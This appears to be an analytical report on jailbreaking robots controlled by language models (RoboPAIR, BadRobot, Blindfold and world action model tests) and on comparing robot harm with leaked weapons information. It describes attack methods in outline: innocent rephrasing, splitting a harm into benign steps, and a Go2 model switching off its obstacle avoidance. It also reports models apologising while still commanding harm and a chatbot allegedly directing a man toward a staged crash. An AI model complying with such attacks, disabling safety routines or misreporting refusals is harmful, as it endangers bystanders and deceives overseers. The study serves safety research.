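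Some of the successful plans were mild. In the published example of a "barrier collision", the plan was to speed up, pass through an entrance and continue at a steady speed, with no mention of a crash. A plain request to ignore a stop sign, one of the seven tasks, worked all five times, so no jailbreak was necessary.

The Jackal was a real robot, but many of its harmful tasks ended with a text response. Its planner could send it to places, map them, inspect objects and report back. For the bomb task, the planner used its map to output that the bomb should go near a person at a desk. When the task was to knock a shelf onto someone, the planner sent the robot to the shelf and received information that a slight force would tip it. The planner then output that it would knock the shelf over, but the published transcript contains no command to push it.

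The jailbroken Jackal also made unprompted suggestions, such as how to use desks and chairs as weapons. A chatbot could have given the same advice, but the robot also found out what was in the room, which could help an attacker elsewhere.

For the Go2, Robey and colleagues used the strictest of their three definitions of success, counting an attempt only if the robot dog physically did what they had asked. The actions were simple, though. The "bomb delivery" consisted of walking one metre and sitting down. Blocking an emergency exit, knocking over a shelf and entering a forbidden area each consisted of walking forward one metre, and the simple follow-up used the same order for all three.

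An order to walk one metre is harmless in an empty room but could trap people if it puts the robot in front of a fire exit. A language model that can't tell which situation it is in has little basis for refusing. Robey and colleagues therefore doubt that an automated attack like RoboPAIR is necessary, and they describe robots run by language models as "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". The near-perfect results of the simple follow-up support them, so RoboPAIR's success rate reflects weak safeguards more than a clever attack.

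In a side experiment on the Go2, the language model had permission to switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, and the researchers got it to do so. The robot then walked into whatever was in its path. The Jackal's planner did not have this permission. A collision-avoidance routine can limit what a jailbreak does only if the manufacturer prevents the language model from disabling it.

In these experiments, the attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access, which the success rate doesn't account for. Largely because of this requirement, and because all three systems lacked the awareness and reasoning to cause harm without detailed prompting in a suitable setting, Robey and colleagues concluded that the technology did not pose a truly catastrophic risk yet. The robots they studied ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Better models weaken the argument about reasoning, but an attacker would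 still need access to a robot.

### Agreement without movement

RoboPAIR worked less well against a newer model. Yeke and colleagues tested RoboPAIR and three BadRobot attacks on a preview of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model for controlling robots. They used 590 images, most of them from existing collections of robot and driving scenes. Each image came with a harmless request and a harmful one that a robot could plausibly carry out there. The model had to answer "okay" or "deny".

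When the researchers made the harmful requests plainly, the model rejected about 88 per cent of them. RoboPAIR got it to agree to between 17 and 81 per cent, depending on the image collection. The most successful attack rephrased the harmful goal in innocent terms. The model agreed to 94 to 99 per cent of these requests in four collections, but only 37 and 29 per cent in the other two. The measured success of the same attack on the same model can therefore vary widely with the scenes the researchers choose.

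The drop from RoboPAIR's perfect scores in 2024 doesn't prove that robots have become safer, because the tests differed. The Go2 had to walk, while Gemini only had to give a one-word answer. The requests also differed. Yeke and colleagues cover 18 kinds of harm, including collisions, crushing, secret recording, discrimination and trespassing, so many of their successful attacks would not injure anyone even if a robot carried them out.

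A one-word answer can also overstate or understate the danger. After a model agrees to an innocent-sounding version of a harmful request, the robot might still do something harmless, and a still image can't show whether its actions would cause harm. Yeke and colleagues recognise this limit and propose adding a physics simulator that updates the scene as the robot acts.

Tests can also make the opposite error, because a robot's language model can refuse in words while still ordering the action, as Zhang and colleagues showed in BadRobot. When they asked GPT-3.5 to attack a person with a knife, its output included an apology to the user and a command for the robot to move the knife to the person. A test that checked only the apology would record a safe refusal.

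Zhang and colleagues think this happens because developers train models carefully on what they tell people but much less on the commands they issue. They also found that ordinary chatbot jailbreaks often had the reverse effect on a robot, which talked threateningly but didn't move. To test robots properly, they had to write 277 new requests for physical misdeeds. A robot's words are therefore poor evidence of what it will do, and the only reliable test is to run its commands.

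### Unsafe motion in a simulator

The newest robot models may not produce any text to check. Liu and colleagues mostly tested *world action models*, which predict how a scene will change and choose the robot's movements at the same time. They also tested models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. Language models wrote the dangerous instructions, and human reviewers watched what the simulated robots did in response.

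The reviewers classed each run as safe movement, a "motion failure" such as freezing or repeating the same movement, or a "catastrophic risk", in which the robot swung erratically or collided with something. Liu and colleagues count both unsafe classes as successful attacks.

| Model | Simulator | Unsafe runs, ordinary instructions | Unsafe runs, attack instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | RoboTwin | 1.6% | 84.2% |
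| X-VLA | RoboTwin | 2.0% | 79.3% |
| Light-WAM | RoboTwin | 1.6% | 71.2% |
| Image-WAM | RoboTwin | 1.1% | 70.2% |
| Motus | RoboTwin | 2.4% | 60.6% |
| X-WAM | RoboTwin | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| Cosmos-Policy | LIBERO | 0.6% | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 0.8% | 5.0% |

The headline figure of 84.2 per cent includes runs in which the robot merely got stuck, so it is not the share of runs in which the robot did something dangerous. For the two models in the LIBERO simulator, every unsafe run was a motion failure and none was a catastrophic risk. A robot arm that freezes over a table may ruin a day's production, but it is unlikely to hurt anybody.

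The word "jailbreak" also fits these results only loosely, because the measure doesn't require the model to have refused anything first. Some of the failures probably came from confusion rather than obedience. When Liu and colleagues added 20 random characters to ordinary instructions that asked for nothing dangerous, LingBot-VA's unsafe runs rose from 1.6 to 5.2 per cent, and X-VLA's from 2.0 to 11.0 per cent.

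Even so, confusion can't explain most of the effect, because the attack instructions produced far more unsafe runs than the random characters did. The results suggest that at least some robot models will attempt a dangerous movement if someone describes it, with no sign that refusal training prevents this.

Attacks that worked once did not always work again when the scene changed. Liu and colleagues took instructions that had succeeded at least once and tried them in 20 different starting layouts. The share that kept working was 82.5 per cent for instructions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 56.4 per cent for those by Claude Opus 4.5 and 41.2 per cent for those by GPT-5.2. A real attacker would face a room that nobody had arranged for the attack, so the success rate in a familiar layout probably overstates how often an attack would work in practice.

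### From the simulator to a real arm

Blindfold is the best direct comparison between simulation and hardware, because Huang and colleagues used the same attack in both, with GPT-4o as the planner. The attack exploits the weakness found in the Go2. Each step looks harmless by itself, and the planner fails to account for their combined effect.

The researchers report the share of orders that get past the safeguards and the share of those orders that the robot then carries out. Multiplying the two gives the share of all orders that end in the intended harmful action, which is the number that matters most for physical risk.

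| Test | Got past the safeguards | Carried out, of those that got past | Carried out, of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in simulator, plain harmful orders | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o in simulator, Blindfold | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |
| Phi-4 in simulator, Blindfold | 98.1% | 46.9% | 46% |
| GPT-4o on real arm, Blindfold | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 20 (60%) |

In the simulator, Blindfold made GPT-4o about ten times as likely to complete a harmful task as a plain order did. Phi-4, a smaller model, was slightly easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o but much worse at completing the task. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern more widely, with larger and commercial models carrying out more of the attacks that got through. More capable models are therefore more dangerous when they fail to refuse, even though they may refuse more often.

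About the same share of orders got past the safeguards on the real arm (90 per cent) as in the simulator (93 per cent), which makes sense because the same language model makes the decision before any motor turns. Of the orders that got past, the share carried out fell from about 78 per cent in the simulator to 67 per cent on the real arm. Overall, the real arm carried out 60 per cent of the orders it was given, but with only 20 orders, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Those orders were also hand-picked, so the drop could be due to chance or to the choice of tasks.

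The 20 orders ranged from striking the user's head to copying private emails, with five each for harming a person with a tool, harming a person directly, damaging property and violating privacy. The 12 completed orders were therefore not all attacks on a person. In the example the researchers describe in most detail, the arm moved towards the toy and its gripper clipped the toy's hair.

Huang and colleagues ran the test with a toy in place of a person and water in place of a toxic liquid, but described these to the planner as a person and a poison. They also gave the planner the objects' coordinates so that the robot's vision errors would not affect the results. A real attacker could not count on the robot finding its target so reliably.

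However, the researchers kept the arm in its built-in safe mode, which limits its speed, acceleration and joint angles. The arm still completed 12 orders. Speed limits can make a collision less forceful, but they don't prevent a robot from doing the wrong thing. Nobody measured how hard the arm touched the toy, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have been hurt.

Older attacks did much worse on the same arm. Huang and colleagues tried the BadRobot methods and POEX, an attack that adds a computer-generated string of text to a harmful order. Both mostly failed to get past the safeguards, and when they succeeded, the arm often carried out the commands incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues had reported jailbreaking a real arm with BadRobot in 2024. Huang and colleagues had added a newer safeguard to their arm, which suggests that success rates on hardware can go out of date as quickly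 as those on chatbots.

### Why researchers rely on simulators

A simulated robot can hit a simulated person thousands of times without hurting anyone or breaking. Researchers can also return every object to the same place after each run, which makes it easier to compare attacks fairly. Huang and colleagues say practical constraints led them to do most of their work in simulators and treat the real arm as a case study.

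Time is one of those constraints. Even in simulation, Liu and colleagues needed about nine hours to run 100 attack instructions, or five and a half minutes each. Their test of different layouts used 1,000 instructions from each language model and up to 20 layouts. At the same speed, one real robot running continuously would need about 76 days to repeat the test for a single language model, not counting repairs or tidying the table between runs.

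Simulators also limit which attacks researchers study. Huang and colleagues combined two existing collections of harmful requests and removed the ones their main simulator could not represent, which left 187. Harms that depend on heat or on how a crowd reacts, for example, are hard to include in a simulated kitchen. The remaining tasks are the ones the software handles well, which may not be the ones that would appeal most to an attacker.

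### How simulation can exaggerate the danger

Simulators often simplify the robot's movements most. A household simulator may treat "pick up the cup" as one action that works whenever the robot is close enough and its hand is empty. A real gripper can miss the cup, drop it or knock it over. Huang and colleagues found evidence of this when they repeated Blindfold in other simulators. More than 90 per cent of the orders got past the safeguards in each one, but the robot carried out noticeably fewer in ManiSkill, which models the physics of handling objects in more detail. They suggest that the robot is harder to control there. If realistic physics makes attacks fail more often in a simulator, they could fail even more often on real hardware.

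Simulators may also leave out the limits that a manufacturer builds into a robot's controller, such as a maximum speed or a routine that stops the arm when it meets resistance. Without these limits, a planner can produce a violent swing in simulation that a real controller would block or slow to a harmless pace. How much protection the limits give depends on the robot. The Go2's language model could turn off obstacle avoidance, while the real arm's safe mode stayed on throughout the test.

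Most experiments also leave out how a victim would react. The toy in the arm experiment could not step back, push the arm away or press an emergency stop. Most people would do at least one of these if a slow robot came at them with a gripper. The toy better represents a person who is asleep, trapped or unable to move quickly.

### How it can miss the danger

Some testing shortcuts make attacks look weaker than they are. To save time, Liu and colleagues predicted a robot's whole movement in advance and ran only the suspicious cases in the full simulator. When they checked this method on 100 instructions, the full simulator found 23 unsafe cases, but the prediction had caught only 17 of them. Most of the missed movements looked safe in the prediction but became unsafe as the robot reacted to its surroundings. Tests based on a written plan or a still image also leave out these reactions.

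Researchers also hold back in ways an attacker would not. Huang and colleagues allowed one attempt per order because repeated failures in a public place would attract attention. An attacker who owned the same model of robot could practise at home until the attack worked, and could also choose the place, time and victim. The researchers were limited to a fixed list of tasks on a laboratory table.

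Researchers cannot ethically run the most informative tests, such as ordering a heavy machine to drive at a person to find out whether it stops. They use toys, water and small robots instead, the conditions in which serious injury is least likely. The absence of severe harm in their experiments is therefore weak evidence that a larger or faster robot would be safe. Researchers could learn more by simulating a larger robot, but the result would depend on how well the simulator modelled the controller and the collision.

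The models' age adds to the uncertainty. The planner in the real-arm test was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the Go2 appeared to use the older GPT-3.5. Newer models may refuse more harmful orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused about 98 per cent of the harmful requests that Yeke and colleagues made without any attack. But if the pattern in the Blindfold results holds, newer models will also complete more of the tasks they fail to refuse.

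A simulator or even a text test can give a reasonable idea of whether the language model will comply, since the physical robot doesn't affect that. Both are much less reliable for predicting whether the robot will finish the task. They are almost useless for predicting how badly it would hurt someone, because that depends on weight, speed, force and the part of the body the robot hits.

Yeke and colleagues include excessive force among their 18 kinds of harm, but they test only whether the model agrees to use it. Researchers could safely measure how hard a robot hits by using a crash-test dummy with force sensors. They could repeat the test with the controller's speed limits on and off, and compare the results with the forces known to bruise skin or break bone.

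## Why can weapons information spread at almost no cost while a robot harms one place?

Someone who gets a dangerous answer out of a chatbot can send it to a million people at almost no cost, and nobody can get the copies back, while someone who jailbreaks a robot controls one machine in one place. People often give this as a reason to worry more about text jailbreaks, but the comparison mixes two kinds of scaling.

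Each copy of a set of weapons instructions gives another person the chance to try an attack. A million people can read instructions for a chemical weapon or a bomb, but each weapon harms only those near it. A contagious disease can spread far from where the attack began, because each victim can infect others.

| | Can more people try it at almost no extra cost? | Can one success spread far from the site? |
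|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a contagious pathogen | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for a toxin, chemical weapon or bomb | Yes | No |
| A command to one robot | No | No |
| A copied jailbreak for a popular robot | Partly, since each person needs a robot | No |

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares two discoveries that could do very different amounts of harm if misused. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence for fear of misuse. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, because even states had struggled to distribute very lethal toxins widely. The other discovery came from Australian researchers, who published an experiment in 2001 in which an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox,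 the worst case was the release of a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop, which Lewis and colleagues describe as a threat to human civilisation. A toxin's sequence is as easy to copy as a virus's, but a toxin, unlike a virus, does not reproduce in its victims and spread to other people.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Esvelt (2018) writes in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that a single well-meaning scientist can "irretrievably release" dangerous information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a hypothetical case in which a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference, and the details are soon widely known.

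The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If 20 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them will is about 64 per cent. A chatbot with a widely known jailbreak could give the same secret to thousands of users, any of whom could post it.

A company that discovers a jailbreak can block it and close the user's account, but it can't delete an answer that somebody has already saved. A saved answer is still less useful than the model that wrote it. Anthropic points out that a capable model can help in real time when someone gets stuck, while a website can't. Novices in the largest laboratory trial kept consulting the models for weeks, which suggests that much of the help comes after the first answer. Anyone who copied the jailbreak itself would get that continuing help, but only until the company blocked it. If the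 model is open-weight, people can copy the model as well as its answers, and the developer can't take back either one.

### One body and one battery

The Go2 robot dog that Robey and colleagues jailbroke weighs 15 kg, can carry up to 10 kg and runs for one to two hours on a battery, according to iFixit's *Unitree Go2*. Unitree's humanoid, the G1, is about 130 cm tall and weighs about 35 kg. The company's *G1 Brochure* (2025) lists a speed of 2 metres per second and a battery life of about two hours. Even if the battery lasted that long at full speed, the G1 could cover only about 14 km. An attacker could keep it running longer by changing the battery, which Robotics 24/7 reports comes out quickly, but the robot could still be in only one place at a time.

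People near the robot can also limit the harm. Most healthy adults could outrun a G1. The Go2 can run at 5 metres per second, faster than many people, but it can chase only one person at a time, and the others can leave, shut a door or fetch help.

Someone who wants to attack ten sites at once needs ten robots. At the Go2's starting price of $1,600, they would cost $16,000, which an organised group could probably afford. Getting each robot to a place where it can hurt people is harder, and the tenth site takes about as much work as the first, whereas making a tenth copy of a text takes almost no work. An attacker who compromised a whole fleet could avoid this limit, because the robots would already be in place.

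### An example with invented numbers

If a million people read a leaked answer and one in 100,000 of them tried to use it, there would be ten attempts. We can compare a single robot attack with two versions of this leak, one about a chemical weapon and one about a contagious pathogen.

| | Attempts | Chance of success per attempt | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer, chemical weapon | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
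| Leaked answer, contagious pathogen | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| One jailbroken robot | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, the chemical leak causes fewer expected deaths than the robot, even though a million people read it. The pathogen leak causes 500 times as many expected deaths as the chemical leak, although each attempt is 100 times less likely to succeed. Free copying led to ten attempts in both leaks, so the difference comes from contagion.

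As in the earlier invented example, the result depends most on the least certain input, here the chance that an attempt with the pathogen succeeds. The leak would cause 10,000 expected deaths if that chance is 1 in 1,000, but 0.01 if it is 1 in a billion. At 1 in 20 million, the leak and the robot would cause the same number of expected deaths.

Doubling the number of readers doubles the expected deaths only if the new readers are as willing and able to attack as the old ones. Once everyone willing and able to attack has the answer, further copies don't add to the expected deaths. All the attempts also depend on the same text, so one serious error in it could make all ten people fail. Language models do make serious errors, such as the wrong DNA sequences in the laboratory trial.

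### When a few events cause most of the deaths

The pathogen accounts for most of the expected harm in the example because of an event that would almost certainly not happen. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when very large events are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. Deaths from epidemics are heavy-tailed, but human height is not, since the tallest person in a crowd of a thousand adds only slightly more than a thousandth of the crowd's total height.

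*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. By their central estimates, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza together caused about 74 per cent of the deaths. The less deadly half of the epidemics caused under 1 per cent.

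Contagion can produce this pattern because infections multiply. If an outbreak starts with one person and each person infects two others, the tenth round has 1,024 new cases. If each person infects 1.5 others on average, the tenth round has about 58. Car crashes don't multiply this way, and Cirillo and Taleb call it a common and damaging error to compare deaths from contagious diseases with deaths from car accidents.

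In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated how quickly epidemics become rarer as they become more severe. They studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and defined intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. Among severe epidemics, the chance of exceeding a given intensity roughly follows a *power law*:

> **Chance of exceeding intensity *i* is proportional to 1 / *i*<sup>0.71</sup>**

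An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore only about a fifth as frequent. Because yearly deaths rise faster than frequency falls, the most intense epidemics contribute the most to total expected deaths.

Death tolls from terrorist attacks are heavy-tailed too, but less so. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, their results correspond to an exponent of about 1.4 in the same kind of formula, so an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. If the formula held exactly, the deadliest tenth of these attacks would cause about half the deaths, and each tenfold step up in size would add less to the expected total than the one before.

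The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack, but Clauset and Woodard put the chance of at least one attack that large during the period they studied at 11 to 35 per cent. An earlier study, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), found that the deadliest attacks fit the same pattern as the small ones. The pattern also held across explosives, firearms, arson and knives. There is no comparable record of robot attacks, but they would probably resemble these attacks more than epidemics, because their harm does not spread from victim to victim.

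Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the tail of the distribution of epidemic deaths. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data and found that a log-normal curve, which eventually falls faster than a power law, fits them at least as well. He also doubts that the historical record is complete, because the only epidemic it contains between the 730s and 1485 is the Black Death, and smaller ones surely went unrecorded.

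Corral's objection mainly affects estimates of how likely the very worst pandemics are, which are higher under a power law. Even in the log-normal curve he fits, the mean death toll is several hundred times the median, so the largest epidemics, unlike the largest car crashes, account for most of the deaths.

### From natural epidemics to a deliberate one

Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as Covid-19 occurs about every 59 years on average, and one like the 1918 influenza about every 400 years. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) used simulations instead of historical frequencies and put the yearly chance of a pandemic with Covid-19's death toll at 2 to 3 per cent. They expect respiratory pandemics to kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, although a typical year would have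 far fewer deaths.

These estimates come from natural outbreaks, so they show how many people a contagious disease can kill once it spreads, but not how often anyone will try to release one. They are also a poor guide to what would happen after a release, because Cirillo and Taleb counted only epidemics that had killed more than 1,000 people. An attacker's pathogen could infect a few people and die out. Anyone who uses the historical average of 4.9 million deaths as the loss per release is assuming that the attacker has already done the hardest part, which is starting a large epidemic.

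Even a small chance of a pandemic can outweigh many local attacks. Covid-19 killed about 3.5 million people in 72 weeks, according to the figures Marani and colleagues use. If text jailbreaks raised the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic that deadly by 1 in 100,000, they would add about 35 expected deaths a year. To match that, robot jailbreaks would have to cause 35 more attacks a year, each killing one person. If the increase were 1 in 1,000, it would take 3,500 more attacks a year.

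No experiment could measure an increase of 1 in 100,000. Someone who accepts all the evidence on heavy tails can still think text jailbreaks add little if they believe the true increase is closer to 1 in a billion. Data on past pandemics can't settle that disagreement, because it depends on how much the models help and how many people would use that help to attack.

### Few capable readers

Spreading weapons information widely adds little harm if hardly anyone can use it. Lewis and colleagues note that only large, state-like groups could build a nuclear weapon even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. If only ten people could follow a set of instructions and five already knew the method, a million copies would help at most five people.

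Lewis and colleagues also explain that copying does matter when it reaches many unsophisticated attackers, who might never find even an easy idea themselves, rather than a few sophisticated ones, who probably would. But the information helps only those who can do the rest of the work, and the laboratory trial suggests that many novices cannot, even with a model's help. The people to worry about most are those with enough training to carry out the instructions but not enough to work them out, and nobody knows how many of them want to cause mass casualties.

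More people may become able to use a leaked answer over time. Lewis and colleagues recommend judging information by its future as well as its present danger, because the techniques it depends on can become much cheaper. An answer that is useless to almost everybody today will still be available when more people can follow it.

### Facts that are already public

A chatbot that repeats public information can still create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, as news coverage of horsepox did. Scientists assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought commercially. Esvelt says this surprised nobody familiar with synthetic biology, because researchers had already assembled much larger genomes. But most people would not have made the connection to dangerous viruses, and news articles explained it to them.

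Publicity can also lead people to attempt attacks they would not otherwise have considered. According to Lewis and colleagues, al-Qaeda began a biological weapons programme because of American concern about bioterrorism. This is good evidence that publicity can increase the number of attempts, but not that it makes them more likely to succeed.

The estimate of added harm should still be lower when the information is already public. In the invented example, suppose nine of the ten people would have found the pathogen instructions elsewhere and had the same chance of success. The leak then adds 10 expected deaths instead of 100. If all ten would have found them, it adds none. A similar reduction would apply to the robot's 0.5 expected deaths.

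### Copying a robot jailbreak

A jailbreak prompt for a popular robot is also text, so its author can post it as easily as a weapon recipe. Many people can therefore try the same robot jailbreak, although each of them still needs a robot.

Suppose ten people buy the same robot and use the same prompt, with the chances in the example unchanged. Expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 5, which is 25 times the figure for the chemical leak, so a text jailbreak can be less dangerous even though text is easier to copy. The robot figure is still only a twentieth of that for the pathogen leak, because each robot attack remains local.

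No published study appears to have tested how well a shared jailbreak works on other people's robots. Even in simulation, many of the instructions that Liu and colleagues tested stopped working when the objects in the scene moved. But a simple reworded order worked on the Go2 almost every time, so an attacker might not need anyone else's prompt. If robots are that easy to jailbreak, copying prompts will not add many attacks, and the number will depend mainly on how many people want to hurt someone with a robot and can get one close enough.

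## How many steps separate a jailbroken output from an injury?

Several steps must go right before a jailbroken robot injures someone, including getting it close to the victim. The steps for turning a chatbot's answers into a weapon are longer and harder, and other people have more time to stop the attacker.

The table below compares the two chains using invented probabilities. Both attackers already intend harm and have already got the model to comply.

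| Step | Weapon made with a chatbot's advice | Chance | Attack with a jailbroken robot | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He turns the answers into a workable plan | 1 in 2 | The model writes commands that the robot can run | 4 in 5 |
| 2 | He acquires the materials | 1 in 5 | The commands get past the controller and its safety limits | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | He produces a working weapon | 1 in 10 | The robot reaches a person | 1 in 2 |
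| 4 | He releases it where it can harm people | 1 in 10 | The robot strikes hard enough to injure | 1 in 2 |
| **All four** | | **1 in 1,000** | | **1 in 10** |

With these numbers, the robot attack is 100 times as likely to succeed. It may also take only a minute, while making the weapon could take months, and in that time a supplier might report an odd order or the attacker might poison himself.

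The chance of success at each step limits how much advice on that step can help. A model that made good planning certain would only double the weapon-seeker's overall chance, to 1 in 500, because he already had an even chance of planning well. Perfect help with production would raise his overall chance tenfold.

There is little evidence for the robot's numbers. The real arm in the Blindfold experiment completed 12 of 20 harmful orders, which roughly covers the first two steps but provides little information about the last two.

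A robot may also do something that its plan didn't specify and the attacker didn't intend. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that plans written in language leave out force, friction and timing. The same movement can be safe or dangerous depending on the robot's position and what it is touching. Small errors in what the robot sees can grow as they pass through planning and control, and robots often continue when they should slow down and look again. These errors can make an attack miss its target, but they can also injure a bystander, so the chance of some injury is higher than the chance of the intended one.

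### Linked failures and repeated attempts

Multiplying the four chances assumes that people who succeed at one step are no more likely than anyone else to succeed at the next. But people skilled at one step are often skilled at another. Suppose one attacker in ten can produce the weapon and one in ten can release it. If these are the same people, one in ten can do both, instead of one in a hundred, and the chance that all four steps succeed rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

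The same applies to robots. A machine with a strict speed limit may block a violent command and also move too slowly to injure anyone. If the robots that accept the command are also the ones that hit hard enough to injure someone, the robot attack's chance of causing an injury doubles to 1 in 5.

Retrying helps the robot attacker more. Ten independent attempts would give him about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with about 1 per cent for the weapon-seeker. But the weapon-seeker can fail at production in private and retry that step without repeating the whole chain. Ten independent tries at production alone would raise his overall chance to about 1 in 150.

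These figures are based on the assumption that each failure is due to chance. But if nine in ten attackers lack the skill to produce the weapon, those nine will probably fail on their tenth attempt for the same reason they failed on their first. Similarly, repeating a command doesn't help if the robot's controller always blocks it.

The attacker must also avoid arrest to try again. Suppose each robot attack has a 10 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of failing and ending in arrest. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens will succeed only a quarter of the time.

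The outcomes of attacks by different people can be linked too. If ten people each make one robot attack with a 1 in 10 chance of success, the expected number of successes is one, whether or not the outcomes are linked. The chance that all ten succeed is 1 in 10 billion if the attacks are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if they all depend on the same software flaw.

### Why a short chain doesn't raise the harm ceiling

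If every step of the robot attack were certain to work, the attack would injure someone ten times as often. The most harm one attack could do would stay the same, because the robot would be no heavier or faster. That maximum depends on what happens after the last step, such as how many people a robot can hit before someone stops it, or whether a disease spreads.

With the chances in the table, a weapon that would kill 100 people causes as many expected deaths as a robot that would kill one. A weapon that would kill 10,000 causes 100 times as many as the robot, even though it almost always fails.

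The Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on robot safety, argues in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* that robots can cause harm without relying on a person to act for them. In a case now in litigation, Google's Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The institute argues that an AI with a body would not have needed him to carry out the plan.

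A robot would not have lost patience, but it would still have needed the truck to arrive. Replacing the person with a robot shortens the chain only if the robot can do the person's work. The institute puts the success rates of robot foundation models at around 80 to 90 per cent per task in controlled tests. At 85 per cent, a job of ten such tasks would succeed about one time in five. The institute concedes that today's AI systems could more easily get people to act for them than control a robot.

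### A well-funded group that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far more money and people than most attackers, but its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on a study based on interviews with key members, reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, but he lacked practical skill with bacteria.

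The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin. The study estimates that the cult produced 450 metric tons of liquid, which probably contained little or no toxin. The liquid did not poison mice, and a member who reportedly fell into a tank of it showed no signs of illness. In 1990, the cult sprayed it from trucks near an airport, the parliament and two American naval bases. In 1993, the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria, but they came from a vaccine strain, and the home-made equipment spread them badly.

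Bleek calls the failure "over determined". The cult probably never had a dangerous strain. If it had, it would probably have struggled to grow the strain, and its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it. Even then, the cult's crude methods would have made few other people ill.

A modern chatbot might have helped with some of these problems, for example by explaining that the vaccine strain was harmless or suggesting why a batch was contaminated. But it could not have supplied a dangerous strain, which the cult was afraid to order in case the police traced the purchase.

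It also could not have done the laboratory work. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the study, said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). In the 2025 laboratory trial, some novices picked up part of this skill within weeks, but very few completed all the core tasks, with or without AI.

The cult might also have ignored good advice. Its members sprayed the liquid even after seeing that it did not harm mice. A chatbot can help a group find an answer faster, but it can't make the group act on it.

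The cult was developing chemical weapons at the same time, and these worked better. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). Danzig said that people with the right training can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon. Written advice may therefore help a chemical programme more than a biological one, although people with that training also need it less.

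Aum's history also shows how chance can interrupt a long chain. In 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, though the police did not know they existed. Three years later, neighbours complained of a foul smell from the anthrax spraying. Police collected samples but did not test them until after the attack on the underground.

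Danzig and his co-authors (CNAS, 2011) compared dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, because many of them prove harmless but a few do not. Aum's record suggests that its attempts were not independent, because further batches made the same way would probably have failed too. The cult killed people only with a different kind of weapon.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Several attackers in 2025 and 2026 asked chatbots for help, but investigators have rarely established what difference the answers made.

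On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone anonymously. The sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers contained only public information and included warnings against illegal activity.

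Fortune (2025) reported that the explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. The sheriff thought Livelsberger had probably planned something worse, but the steel vehicle absorbed much of the force. When CBS published its report, officials still did not know what had set off the explosion.

Livelsberger probably did not need a jailbreak. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter asked ChatGPT Livelsberger's 22 questions and got detailed answers to 21 of them in under eight minutes. Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, saw nothing in the answers that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the model should have refused. They could both be right, because an answer can break a company's rules without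 adding much to what an attacker could do.

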